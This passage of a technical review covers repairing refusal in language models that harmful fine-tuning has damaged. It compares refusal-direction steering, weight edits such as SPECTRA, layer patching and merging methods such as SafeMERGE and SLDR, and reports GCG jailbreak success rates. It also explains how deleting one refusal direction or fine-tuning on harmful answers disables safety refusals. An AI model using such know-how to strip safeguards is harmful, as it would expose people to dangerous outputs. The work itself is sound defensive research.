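| Clean model's | 13 | 4% | 10.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Clean model's | 14 | 20% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 1% |
| Damaged model's | 13 | 25% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Damaged model's | 14 | 27% | 18.6% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Damaged minus clean | 13 | 4% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 3% |
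| Damaged minus clean | 14 | 18% | 14.4% | 4.6% | 1% |

Using the clean model's direction at the damaged model's layer worked best overall, and Chhabra and colleagues used that combination in all their later experiments. The gain against GCG is large, but the last column shows that this damaged model already refused every plain harmful request. Adding the direction therefore made the model more resistant to attack, but there were no lost refusals to restore on plain requests.

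The table also has no row for the clean Llama-2, so it doesn't show how much of the 31% comes from the medical fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues report a 34.5% GCG success rate against the clean Llama-2-7B, though on different requests and with a string optimised for each one. Some of the weakness the edit fixed may have been there before the fine-tuning.

The difference between layers is also hard to interpret. Moving the clean direction up one layer raised GCG success from 4% to 20%, although neighbouring layers usually have similar states. Either the edit is very sensitive to its location or the measurement is noisy, and results from one model aren't enough to determine which. The layer or token position that the direction came from changed in all five fine-tuned models that Chhabra and colleagues examined. In the law and finance versions of Llama-2, the source moved from layer 14 to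 layer 12. In a medical version of Gemma-2-9B, it moved from layer 31 to layer 21, while in a finance version it stayed at layer 31 but changed token position.

### A weaker signal from below

Chhabra and colleagues then looked for the cause of the damage at layer 13, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They measured how much the layer's attention and MLP modules add along a refusal direction when the model reads a harmful prompt. The fine-tuned model's modules added about a quarter less than the clean model's, whether the direction came from the clean model or the fine-tuned one.

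A module's output can shrink because its weights have changed or because its input has. Write W₁ and x₁ for the output matrix and its input in the clean model, and W₂ and x₂ for the same things in the damaged model. The lost signal splits into two parts:

r·W₁x₁ − r·W₂x₂ = r·(W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r·W₁(x₁ − x₂)

The first term on the right is the loss due to the changed weights, and the second is the loss due to the changed input. Almost all of the loss was in the second term. Layer 13 still worked nearly as before, but it was receiving a weaker signal from the layers below. Steering at layer 13 makes up for the weaker signal without undoing the changes that caused it.

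This fits the lockstep patching result in Llama-3.1-8B, where damaged upper layers could still refuse once they received a clean state. Both repairs act in the middle of the network and supply something the damaged lower layers no longer provide. Patching supplies the whole clean state, while steering supplies only its component along r. But a loss of a quarter is mild, and a model that has learned to comply with nearly every harmful request may have lost much more.

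Chhabra and colleagues attribute the better results from the clean model's direction to selectivity. At the last prompt token, where the model picks the first word of its reply, the edit along that direction was much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The difference was small along the damaged model's direction. The weaker signal does not explain the better results, since the signal had weakened by about the same share along both directions.

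But the clean direction came from that same last token, while the damaged model's direction came from four tokens earlier. The advantage may come entirely from the token position rather than the choice of model. The comparison does not include a direction from the damaged model's last token, which would settle this.

It may not be possible to find a badly damaged model's own refusal direction. The selection procedure picks the candidate whose removal most reduces refusal, but a model that refuses almost nothing has little refusal left to reduce. Arditi and colleagues also drop any harmful prompt that the model does not seem likely to refuse, and after a strong attack few prompts might remain. This also affects the choice of layer, because the recommended layer is the one where the procedure finds the damaged model's direction. The user would then have to take the direction from the clean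 model and test layers by adding it.

### From steering to a weight edit

Ordinary steering needs extra code that changes the hidden state each time the model runs. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment), builds the change into the weights. It edits the matrix W that produces an attention or MLP module's output, h = Wx, which is then added to the residual stream.

The first step is to find the part of W that matters most on harmful prompts. Chhabra and colleagues run the damaged model on such prompts and collect the module's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. They then look for the matrix W̃ of limited rank ρ that best reproduces the outputs WX. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) of WX gives the answer. If the columns of U are the ρ directions in which the outputs are largest, then

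W̃ = ΠW, with Π = UUᵀ

where Π is a projection that keeps the part of an output lying in those directions and deletes the rest. The second step adds a multiple of the clean model's refusal direction r:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW̃

To see what this does, apply the edited matrix to any input x:

h′ = W′x = Wx + α r rᵀΠWx = h + α(rᵀΠh) r = h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh

This is the steering formula with a strength β that depends on the prompt. β is large when the module's output already points along r within the directions that harmful prompts use, and small otherwise.

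The two-number example shows how selective the edit is when Π keeps everything. If a module outputs (2, 3) on a harmful request and (1, 2) on a harmless one, and r is scaled to length 1, the outputs' components along r are 3.6 and 2.2. With α = 0.5, the edit pushes the outputs by 1.8 and 1.1. The push on the harmless request is still more than half as large as the push on the harmful one, so Π has to remove most of the push on harmless requests.

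Π is a loose filter. Chhabra and colleagues kept 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions for the medical Llama-2 and 3,096 for the legal one. A projection that keeps so many dimensions could easily let through much of a harmless prompt's output, so the formula alone does not guarantee that the edit leaves harmless prompts unaffected. The measured rate of false refusals barely changed, which is better evidence that harmless prompts are safe. The filter also does not seem to be what makes the method effective. GCG attacks on the medical model succeeded 6% of the time with the filter and 4% without it, as the table shows, and the filtered edit used about five times the α.

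The derivation also shows that SPECTRA only amplifies a signal the module already produces. If fine-tuning had removed that signal, β would be near zero and the edit would do almost nothing. If the signal had changed sign, the edit would push the state away from refusal. Plain steering avoids this problem because it adds the same vector whatever the model computes.

### Switching the push on and off

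Two other methods also make the strength depend on the prompt, but they act while the model runs. One is CAST (conditional activation steering; Bruce Lee and colleagues, 2025). *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of method as a switch. Such a method compares the prompt's hidden state with a stored example of what harmful prompts look like. If the similarity is above a threshold, it adds the refusal direction at full strength. Otherwise, α is zero.

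AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, replaces the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is a fixed strength. The matrix has to turn harmless states into roughly zero and harmful states into roughly r. Sheng and colleagues meet the first requirement by collecting hidden states from many harmless prompts and finding the directions that those states leave unused, which mathematicians call the null space. They build Δ so that it responds only to the part of a state in those unused directions. They then fit it to the second requirement by least squares, a calculation with an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient training.

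The method depends on hidden states having many dimensions. If a state had only two numbers, harmless states at (0, 2) and (2, 2) would span both dimensions, and only the zero matrix would map both to zero. A state of 4,096 numbers has more directions that harmless prompts barely use, but a varied enough set of harmless prompts will use every direction a little. Sheng and colleagues therefore promise a push that is nearly, rather than exactly, zero on harmless prompts.

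CAST and AlphaSteer were both designed to defend working chat models against jailbreaks. They are harder to use for repair because fine-tuning shifts the hidden states they rely on. This shift often made the clean model's probe threshold fail on damaged models, so CAST's threshold would probably need resetting too, and AlphaSteer's matrix would need refitting.

### Is refusal one direction?

Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. *Minionese* (2026) summarises the main challenge to this claim, from Wollschläger and colleagues in 2025, who found cones of directions that can all control refusal. For a repair, the important question is whether adding one direction is enough. Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that it is, at least for refusals of harmful requests in undamaged models.

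The most direct test is by Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one, two, three or five directions at once, and counted steering as successful only if the reply was also coherent. One direction induced refusals nearly as well as five, and removing one was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests. Three ways of extracting the directions gave different vectors that worked about equally well.

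*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) used another method, which extracts several directions in order of importance. In Qwen3-8B, the first direction induced refusals of harmless sentences. The second did so for a few sentences but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the third and fourth had no meaningful effect. According to the paper, mistakes in its implementation may have contributed to this result.

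Most of the evidence on the other side uses broader definitions of refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Removing the safety direction stopped most refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

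Wang and colleagues similarly found that even five directions did not reliably control the model's refusals when it was instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests also spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. A single direction may therefore restore safety refusals but not every kind of refusal that fine-tuning removed.

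Different directions can still have similar effects when added. Joad and colleagues steered along each of their 11 directions and got almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more detail. This may be because they act through mostly the same connections between later modules, as Cheng and colleagues found for refusal vectors obtained in three ways. Those vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Roughly a tenth of all the connections examined was enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. The choice of vector may matter less than whether fine-tuning has left those connections working.

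Refusal training may affect how concentrated refusal is in a single direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that many refusals in training data open with the same words. Training on each refusal pushes the model's last hidden state toward the output vector of the first refusal token, so if that token is always "I", every example pushes the same way. In OLMo-2-1B, more varied openings were associated with refusals that spread over more dimensions and were harder to remove by deleting one direction. The study tests only removal, in one small model, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also be harder to repair by adding a direction.

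Adding a refusal direction can fail when later layers override it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward a compliant persona at layer 20, which cut its refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised the rate only to 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%.

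If fine-tuning makes a model compliant in a similar way, adding a refusal direction below the layer where compliance takes over could fail however well the direction is chosen. But the failure at layer 14 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because adding the direction there evidently did some harm of its own, perhaps by being too strong. When Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at layer 22, the model refused 85.9% of requests, but when they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, it refused only 31.9%. The compliance also came from a steering vector, and a fine-tuned model may suppress refusal at other layers or in several places at once.

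## Does one direction recover as much refusal as a restored layer?

Adding one direction recovers less refusal than restoring a layer in Llama-3.1-8B, but nearly as much in OLMo-2-13B. Most of the evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested both kinds of repair on damaged models. Their samples are small, and the repairs differ in more than the number of directions they restore.

### Three repairs in one notation

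Let h(x) be the damaged model's hidden state at some layer when it reads prompt x, and let h_clean(x) be the clean model's state at the same place. The difference between them is

d(x) = h_clean(x) − h(x)

It contains whatever the damaged model has lost by that layer, and it also cancels whatever fine-tuning has added. The three repairs are:

- **Full restoration:** h′ = h(x) + d(x)
- **Rank-one summary:** h′ = h(x) + (u·d(x)) u
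- **Refusal steering:** h′ = h(x) + αr

Full restoration gives exactly the clean state. The rank-one summary keeps only the part of d(x) along one unit vector u, and the dot product u·d(x) sets the amount for each prompt. Steering adds the same vector αr for every prompt.

Lee and colleagues choose u from the differences. They use the d(x) of every test prompt as the columns of a matrix D and take its first left singular vector, which is the direction that maximizes the sum of (u·d(x))² over all the prompts.

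An example with a two-number hidden state shows what each step discards. It uses two harmful prompts, A and B, and a harmless prompt, C, that fine-tuning has not affected.

| Prompt | Damaged state | Clean state | Full restoration adds | Rank-one summary adds | Steering adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B (harmful) | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
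| C (harmless) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

The two harmful differences are larger in the first number than in the second, and u is (1, 0). The rank-one summary therefore restores only the first number. It keeps 80% of the total squared difference (20 out of 25).

For steering, the clean model's harmful average is (4.5, 2) and its harmless state is (0, 2), so r = (4.5, 0). Setting α = 2/3 gives a push of (3, 0), which is too small for A and too large for B, and also moves C, which needed no repair. Here r points the same way as u, but in a real model the two can differ, because r comes from comparing two kinds of prompt in one model and u comes from comparing two models on the same prompts.

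The rank-one summary is useful for testing how much of the restored state's effect one direction can reproduce. It takes no less compute than full restoration, since calculating u·d(x) requires the clean model's state for every prompt.

### The transplant in four damaged models

Lee and colleagues ran this test on four damaged models: Yi-1.5-9B, OLMo-2-13B and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA changed all seven weight matrices in each layer of one Llama version over five epochs (passes through the training data), and only the four attention matrices in each layer of the other over three epochs.

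They patched at six layers spread through each network, using the lockstep method, and let the damaged model write its reply. A third arm of the experiment, the complement, adds back everything except the part along u:

h′ = h(x) + d(x) − (u·d(x)) u

Each score is the share of 40 AdvBench prompts that the patched model refused. All four models passed the checks, which included an unpatched run and a run that copied the damaged state into itself.

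| Damaged model | Layer patched | Full restoration | Rank-one summary | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven matrices | 18 of 32 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven matrices | 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only | 22 of 32 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only | 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
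| OLMo-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 22 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On Llama, adding one direction recovers at most 39% of the refusal that restoring the layer recovers, and on Yi it recovers about a fifth. On OLMo-2-13B, it recovers 89% at layer 17 and all of it at layer 22.

With 40 prompts, a score of 0.35 means 14 refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.22 to 0.50. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0.82 and 0.93 on OLMo, but not the gap between 0.35 and 0.90 on Llama. A more serious limitation is that each model comes from a single training run. OLMo-2-13B is the only model where one direction was enough, and a second run might behave differently. Lee and colleagues also give results for only one or two of the six layers in each model, so the table doesn't show how the rank-one summary changes with depth.

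Lee and colleagues calculated u from the same prompts they used to score it. This favours the rank-one summary, because u fits those prompts as well as any single direction can. Poor transfer to new prompts therefore can't explain the failures on Llama and Yi.

### When neither part is enough

The complement arm helps explain the failures. On OLMo the complement restores almost nothing, as we would expect if u carries the refusal signal. But at layer 26 of the more broadly trained Llama, the complement brings refusal to 0.68 and the rank-one summary only to 0.03, so most of what matters for refusal there lies outside the direction of largest difference.

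In the attention-only Llama, the rank-one summary alone gives no refusals and the complement alone gives a refusal rate of at most 0.10, but the full state, which combines them, gives at least 0.93. The damaged upper layers may need several components of the clean state at once. Alternatively, each part may push the model toward refusal, but not enough to change the reply.

Under the second explanation, a single direction other than u might still be enough. Suppose that in the two-number example the later layers produce a refusal for prompt A only if its two numbers sum to at least 6.5. The clean state (5, 2) sums to 7, so full restoration works. The rank-one summary gives (5, 1), which sums to 6, and the complement gives (1, 2), which sums to 3, so neither restores the refusal. But the part of d(A) along the diagonal direction is (2.5, 2.5), and adding it alone gives (3.5, 3.5), which sums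 to 7 and restores the refusal.

The Llama result therefore rules out the direction along which the two models differ most. It doesn't rule out every single direction.

### The largest difference may have little to do with refusal

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) provides direct evidence that the direction of largest difference can be a poor guide to refusal. Nakamura compared three chat models with their base models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Nakamura built the same kind of matrix from the differences on harmful prompts and compared its top singular vector with the chat model's refusal direction. Even with identical formatting for both models, the cosine similarity was only 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

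The top vector mostly reflected a shift that also occurred on harmless prompts. When Nakamura subtracted the average difference on harmless prompts, the similarity rose to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen.

The same problem could affect Lee and colleagues' u, because they built D from harmful prompts alone and subtracted nothing. Harmful fine-tuning may change the style or length of all the model's answers, and that change could dominate D. Nakamura's correction is easy to apply to a clean and a damaged model, but it might also remove something useful. A general shift toward compliance would appear on harmless prompts too, and undoing that shift could help restore refusal.

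Nakamura also tested whether the directions that account for more of the difference affect behaviour more. In Llama, removing the first singular vector through the middle layers reduced refusal from 0.97 to 0.84. Removing the second did not reduce it (0.99), and removing any one of the next three gave 0.94. Removing the top three together left refusal at 0.80 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.00 in Gemma, where removing the first alone had already eliminated it.

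Models therefore seem to differ in how much refusal depends on a single direction of change, and Llama is again among those where it depends less on one. These findings are only analogous to the transplant results, because Nakamura studied what safety training adds to a base model, which may not be what harmful fine-tuning later removes. He also removed directions from working models instead of restoring them to damaged ones.

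Repairs with a rank between one and full may be a better compromise. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a weight correction built from the strongest directions of a safety signal, and reports that 20 directions are enough to restore a harmfully fine-tuned model's earlier level of safety. These are directions in weight matrices, so the number doesn't carry over to hidden states, but the result makes the intermediate ranks missing from Lee and colleagues' table more interesting. If five or twenty directions of D recovered as much refusal as the full state, Llama's problem would come from using only one direction, and a compact repair would still be possible.

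### Restoring the right amount of the refusal direction

The rank-one summary and refusal steering differ in two ways. One uses u with an amount that varies by prompt, and the other uses r with a fixed amount. Combining r with the varying amount separates the two, and Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the notation above, with v as the clean model's refusal direction scaled to length 1, their repair is

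h′ = h(x) + λ(v·d(x)) v

Setting λ = 1 moves the damaged state to the clean model's position along v and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. They tried different layers and values of λ, some above 1, and compared the results with patches along random directions.

They applied the repair to models that had lost their refusals in one of three ways. The first was a weight edit that deletes the refusal direction. The second was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for harmful answers it wrote itself. The third was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 64 harmful answers. In both model families, the repair worked well after the weight edit and partially after reinforcement learning. It had essentially no effect after supervised fine-tuning.

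The patch's success after deletion shows that it can work when the model has lost the refusal direction. Its failure after supervised fine-tuning is more relevant, because Lee and colleagues also damaged their models that way. If the model still complies after its position along v returns to the clean value, a weak signal along v cannot be its only problem.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The fine-tuned Llama's score on a grade-school mathematics test had fallen from 76.9 to 2.4, and a targeted repair could hardly have restored normal refusals in a model that badly damaged. But Qwen's score fell only from 83.8 to 74.6, and the repair failed there too. The formula also describes a patch at one layer and token position, so later layers can still attend to damaged states elsewhere in the prompt. Kabir and Tiganj trained one model per method and family and did not test full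 restoration on those models, so we don't know whether restoring the whole clean state would have succeeded where v failed.

The amount can also come from the damaged model itself, as it does in SPECTRA, the weight edit by Chhabra and colleagues. This removes the need to run the clean model. But Chhabra and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts lay closer together in the fine-tuned model, relative to their spread, along all three directions they measured. An amount taken from the damaged model will therefore tend to distinguish the two kinds of prompt less well.

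### How far a fixed push gets

Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, adding the clean model's refusal direction to the damaged model's hidden state over bands of adjacent layers. They tested four strengths and two rules for applying the direction. With the best combination, Llama's refusal rate reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the clean model. With one combination, Qwen reached 0.98, compared with 0.99 in the clean model, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

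The Llama figure is probably too high, because it is the best of many combinations and some will score well by chance. It is also almost the same as the rank-one summary's best score of 0.35. The two repairs used different directions and layers, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the result is no evidence that varying the amount by prompt is enough to make a one-direction repair work on Llama.

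Steering is probably weaker because r comes entirely from the clean model, so it contains no information about what fine-tuning later added. If fine-tuning added a push toward compliance, d(x) cancels that push, whereas r leaves it in place and has to outweigh it. Zhong and Li's experiment with a compliant persona fits this explanation, since removing the persona direction restored more refusals than adding the refusal direction did.

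The weight changes support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues found that the fine-tuning update writes 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly along the refusal direction as along a random one. An average direction in a 4,096-dimensional state receives a tiny part of the update, so even 2.5 times that amount leaves nearly all of the change in other directions. Small weight changes can still have large effects in later layers, so this doesn't measure how much of the lost refusal lies along r. But the fine-tuning was clearly not a targeted deletion of that direction, the one kind of damage Kabir and Tiganj could repair well.

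Steering has done better on models that were never trained to comply with harmful requests. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) chooses the direction and the layer by comparing hidden states, without relying on the model's refusal phrases. It reports that steering along the chosen direction made weakly aligned models safer with few additional false refusals. These models may only need a stronger refusal signal, since they have no learned compliance to overcome. The selection method could still help with repair, because the usual method needs refusals to measure and a badly damaged model produces hardly any.

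### Removing refusal takes less than restoring it

Lee and colleagues reproduced part of Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction mediates refusal, the part about removing that direction, although the weak results on Llama may seem to conflict with the finding. In clean models, removing the refusal direction at every layer reduced refusal of harmful requests from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal.

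Both results can be true if a refusal depends on several components of the hidden state. Removing any one of them can then prevent the refusal, but restoring it requires all of them. The finding that adding the direction causes refusal comes from models whose safety training was intact. In those models, the other components were already present and the later layers had not learned to comply.

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in a model without fine-tuning damage. Releasing a withheld answer took a more localised patch than restoring the refusal did. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two matched prompts, one that led the model to give an answer and one that led it to withhold the same answer. Copying states from the first run into the second released the answer, and copying them the other way was meant to restore the refusal.

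The question is difficult partly because suppressing an answer and producing a refusal are different outcomes, which the paper scores separately. A repair along one direction might suppress answers without producing refusals, leaving a model that neither helps nor clearly refuses. The prompt caused the withholding in this experiment, so the results don't show how harmful fine-tuning changes the balance between the two outcomes.

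### Seventeen attention heads against one direction

The closest comparison outside refusal is an independent researcher's exploratory experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA fine-tuning had made the damaged model give bad medical advice. The researcher ran it alongside the clean model and replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module, with the clean model's outputs. A search had picked these heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

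For the one-direction repair, the researcher averaged each model's hidden states over the same medical prompts, took the difference between the averages, and removed that direction from the damaged model. A language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which repair had produced each one.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
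| Damaged, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Damaged, 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Clean | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Copying the heads made the damaged model almost as safe as the clean one, while removing the direction closed about a quarter of the gap in safe answers. Copying also worked fairly well in Llama-3.1-8B, where copying 14 components raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model.

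This only loosely supports the pattern in Lee and colleagues' Llama results, because a safe answer here is usually sound advice rather than a refusal. The researcher also removed a direction that fine-tuning had introduced, whereas refusal steering adds one that fine-tuning has weakened. One person did the work, with a single training run for each model, and no medical experts checked the judge.

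The same experiment shows that multiple-choice scores can overstate a direction's effect on written answers. Adding the bad-advice direction to the clean model reduced its preference for safe options in multiple-choice questions from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before. A random direction of the same size left 12 safe, so part of the drop came from disturbing the model. Only two answers were unsafe with the bad-advice direction, compared with one with the random direction.

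Searching over components doesn't always work, either. Arditi and colleagues first studied refusal this way, using activation patching and related methods. According to their blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they found a rough outline of a refusal circuit but gained little insight into how refusal worked, so they turned to directions. However, they wanted to understand a working model, and restoring a set of heads can repair refusals well even if the heads are hard to interpret.

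### Location and content change together

In these experiments, the repairs that followed a search also received more information, so their better results don't show that finding the right layers makes a repair work better. In the medical experiment, the 17 heads received values that the clean model had calculated for the question being asked, while the one-direction repair used a direction calculated once from other prompts. The heads may have worked better because the search found the right places or because the clean model supplied better information, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

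Lee and colleagues' transplant and steering results have the same problem. The transplant supplies a complete state that fits the text at one layer, while the steering sweep adds the same vector to every prompt over a band of layers. The gap between 0.95 and 0.37 on Llama reflects both differences.

Their comparison of full restoration with the rank-one summary is cleaner because both act at the same layer of the same damaged model. It shows that, on Llama, what is restored matters even when the layer is fixed. They did not test how much steering would improve at a layer chosen by a patching sweep.

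The choice of layer could plausibly matter a great deal for steering. The usual procedure took its refusal direction for Llama-3 8B from layer 12. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, restoring even the complete clean state at that depth recovered almost no refusals. If the damaged layers above layer 12 can cancel the effect of the whole clean state, a moderate change to one component of it at layer 12 will probably fail too.

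A crossed experiment would test every kind of content at every location. The location could be either the shallowest layer where full restoration works or the layer that the refusal-direction procedure recommends. At each one, the damaged model would receive four kinds of content in turn:

| Content | What it adds | Does it need the clean model for each prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference | d(x) | Yes |
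| Refusal direction, amount from the clean model | (v·d(x)) v | Yes |
| Average difference over harmful prompts, d̄ | d̄ | No |
| Refusal direction, fixed amount | αr | No |

The design should include the average difference, d̄, because it is what remains of full restoration without any prompt-specific information. Adding d̄ to every prompt is steering with a different vector. Unlike r, d̄ includes the average correction for whatever fine-tuning added, so it might work where r fails.

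In a fair test, all eight combinations would act on the same tokens, and each would act on only one layer. The directions and strengths would come from prompts not used in the final scoring, and the scores would come from complete replies to both harmful and harmless requests. Several training runs per model would show whether the contrast between Llama and OLMo is real.

If adding αr came close to full restoration at the layer found by patching but not at the recommended one, the search for that layer would have been worthwhile, and the repaired model could run without the clean one. If only d(x) worked, the benefit would come from the clean model's prompt-specific state. The search would then matter mainly for avoiding layers that are too shallow, since full restoration in Llama works at every measured layer past the transition. If only d̄ worked, steering would have been using the wrong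 vector.

Lee and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the choice of layer explains the whole gap between the two methods on Llama. At layer 18, the full state restores 90% of refusals, while the best-fitting single direction restores 35%. A patching sweep could still improve steering on Llama, but that would require a much better direction as well as a better layer.

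## How can a restored layer be built into a model that is deployed?

Lockstep patching is awkward to deploy because the clean model has to process every token of the prompt and the reply alongside the damaged model. An operator who can run both could serve the clean one instead, which still refuses harmful requests.

Serving the clean model would give up the fine-tuned skill, which may be worth keeping. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on biomedical research questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 55.2% to 72.6%. A useful repair has to restore refusals and keep most of the skill, preferably in a single model.

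### Combining the two models into one

An operator can restore one full layer without running two models. Llama-3.1-8B patched at layer 15 behaves like a model with clean layers 0 to 15 and damaged layers above them, so the operator can build that model directly. If the damage came from LoRA, the operator only needs to remove the adapter from layers 0 to 15.

This also removes anything useful that fine-tuning taught those layers, which make up half the network in Llama and about four fifths in Yi-1.5-9B. Lee and colleagues trained the damaged models in their sweep only on harmful answers, so the results can't show how much of a useful skill would survive. In a separate experiment, they trained only layers 18 to 31 on task data with 5% harmful examples mixed in, and the model still learned its task. But the lower layers stayed unchanged during that training. When layers are trained together,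 they may come to depend on each other's changes, so removing half of those changes could break the skill.

SafeMERGE and two newer methods, SLDR and SafeReAct, are designed to keep more of the fine-tuning. Like the SPECTRA weight edit, they build the repair into the weights or a small adapter, so the clean model doesn't have to run during use. None of them uses a patching sweep to choose its layers, so their results are evidence that repairing selected layers can work, but only indirect evidence for patching.

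### Merging only the layers that stray

SafeMERGE looks for layers where the fine-tuning changed the weights in directions that the model's original chat training did not use. It then mixes those layers with safer ones:

1. Fine-tune the clean model on the useful task with LoRA. For each weight matrix, this gives an update F.
2. Fine-tune a second copy of the clean model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, which gives an update S. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest result.
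3. Subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no chat or safety training, from those of the clean model. Call the difference V.
4. Calculate C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Multiplying F by C keeps mostly the part of F that lies in the directions V changed most.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity ρ between F and CF. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace F with αF + (1 − α)S. Otherwise, keep F.

Suppose a matrix has two outputs and chat training changed only the first. An update of (3, 1) then has ρ = 0.95, and an update of (1, 3) has ρ = 0.32. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, only (1, 3) needs merging. If the safe update is (4, 0) and α = 0.8, the merged update is 0.8 × (1, 3) + 0.2 × (4, 0) = (1.6, 2.4).

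The test ignores sign. An update of (−3, −1) also has ρ = 0.95, so fine-tuning that exactly reversed the chat training would score the same as fine-tuning that repeated it. V also contains everything the model learned in chat training, including how to follow instructions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a layer has become less safe.

Djuhera and colleagues tested the method on two models they had fine-tuned on harmless data, either grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Llama-Guard classified the models' replies to harmful requests from the DirectHarm set. The last column shows Safe LoRA, an earlier method that uses the same test to pick layers but projects their updates onto the directions of V instead of merging them.

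| Model and task | Task accuracy: clean, fine-tuned, SafeMERGE | Unsafe replies: clean, fine-tuned, SafeMERGE | Unsafe replies: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mathematics | 22.7%, 27.4%, 27.0% | 5.0%, 27.8%, 7.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, biomedical | 55.2%, 72.6%, 72.2% | 5.0%, 12.5%, 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 58.4%, 70.1%, 72.9% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 8.2% | 22.3% |
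| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, biomedical | 73.6%, 79.6%, 80.3% | 18.2%, 26.0%, 8.5% | 19.5% |

The merged models kept nearly all of the new skill, and the two Qwen models improved on it slightly. But both merged Qwen models gave far fewer unsafe replies than the clean Qwen. Restoration alone can't explain that, so some of the improvement must come from the extra safety training in S. The damage was also mild, since even the worst model gave unsafe replies to only 28% of the requests.

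Djuhera and colleagues gradually raised τ until the method merged every layer. They count each adapted matrix as a layer, so each transformer layer contains two. Merging as few as eight reduced unsafe replies considerably, and merging more reduced them further. In the reported settings, the method merged 34 of 56 matrices in the mathematics version of Qwen and 28 of 64 in the biomedical version of Llama. The experiment compares selected layers with all layers but not with the same number of random ones, so any eight might have worked.

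### Retraining two layers and switching them on when needed

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, address fine-tuning services whose customers may hide harmful examples among ordinary task data. SLDR stands for Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing. It chooses its layers on the clean model, before any damage occurs:

1. Multiply all the attention and MLP weights in one layer by 1.1 or 1.2, and then by 0.9 or 0.8, leaving the other layers alone.
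2. Each time, give the model harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill time", and count its refusals.
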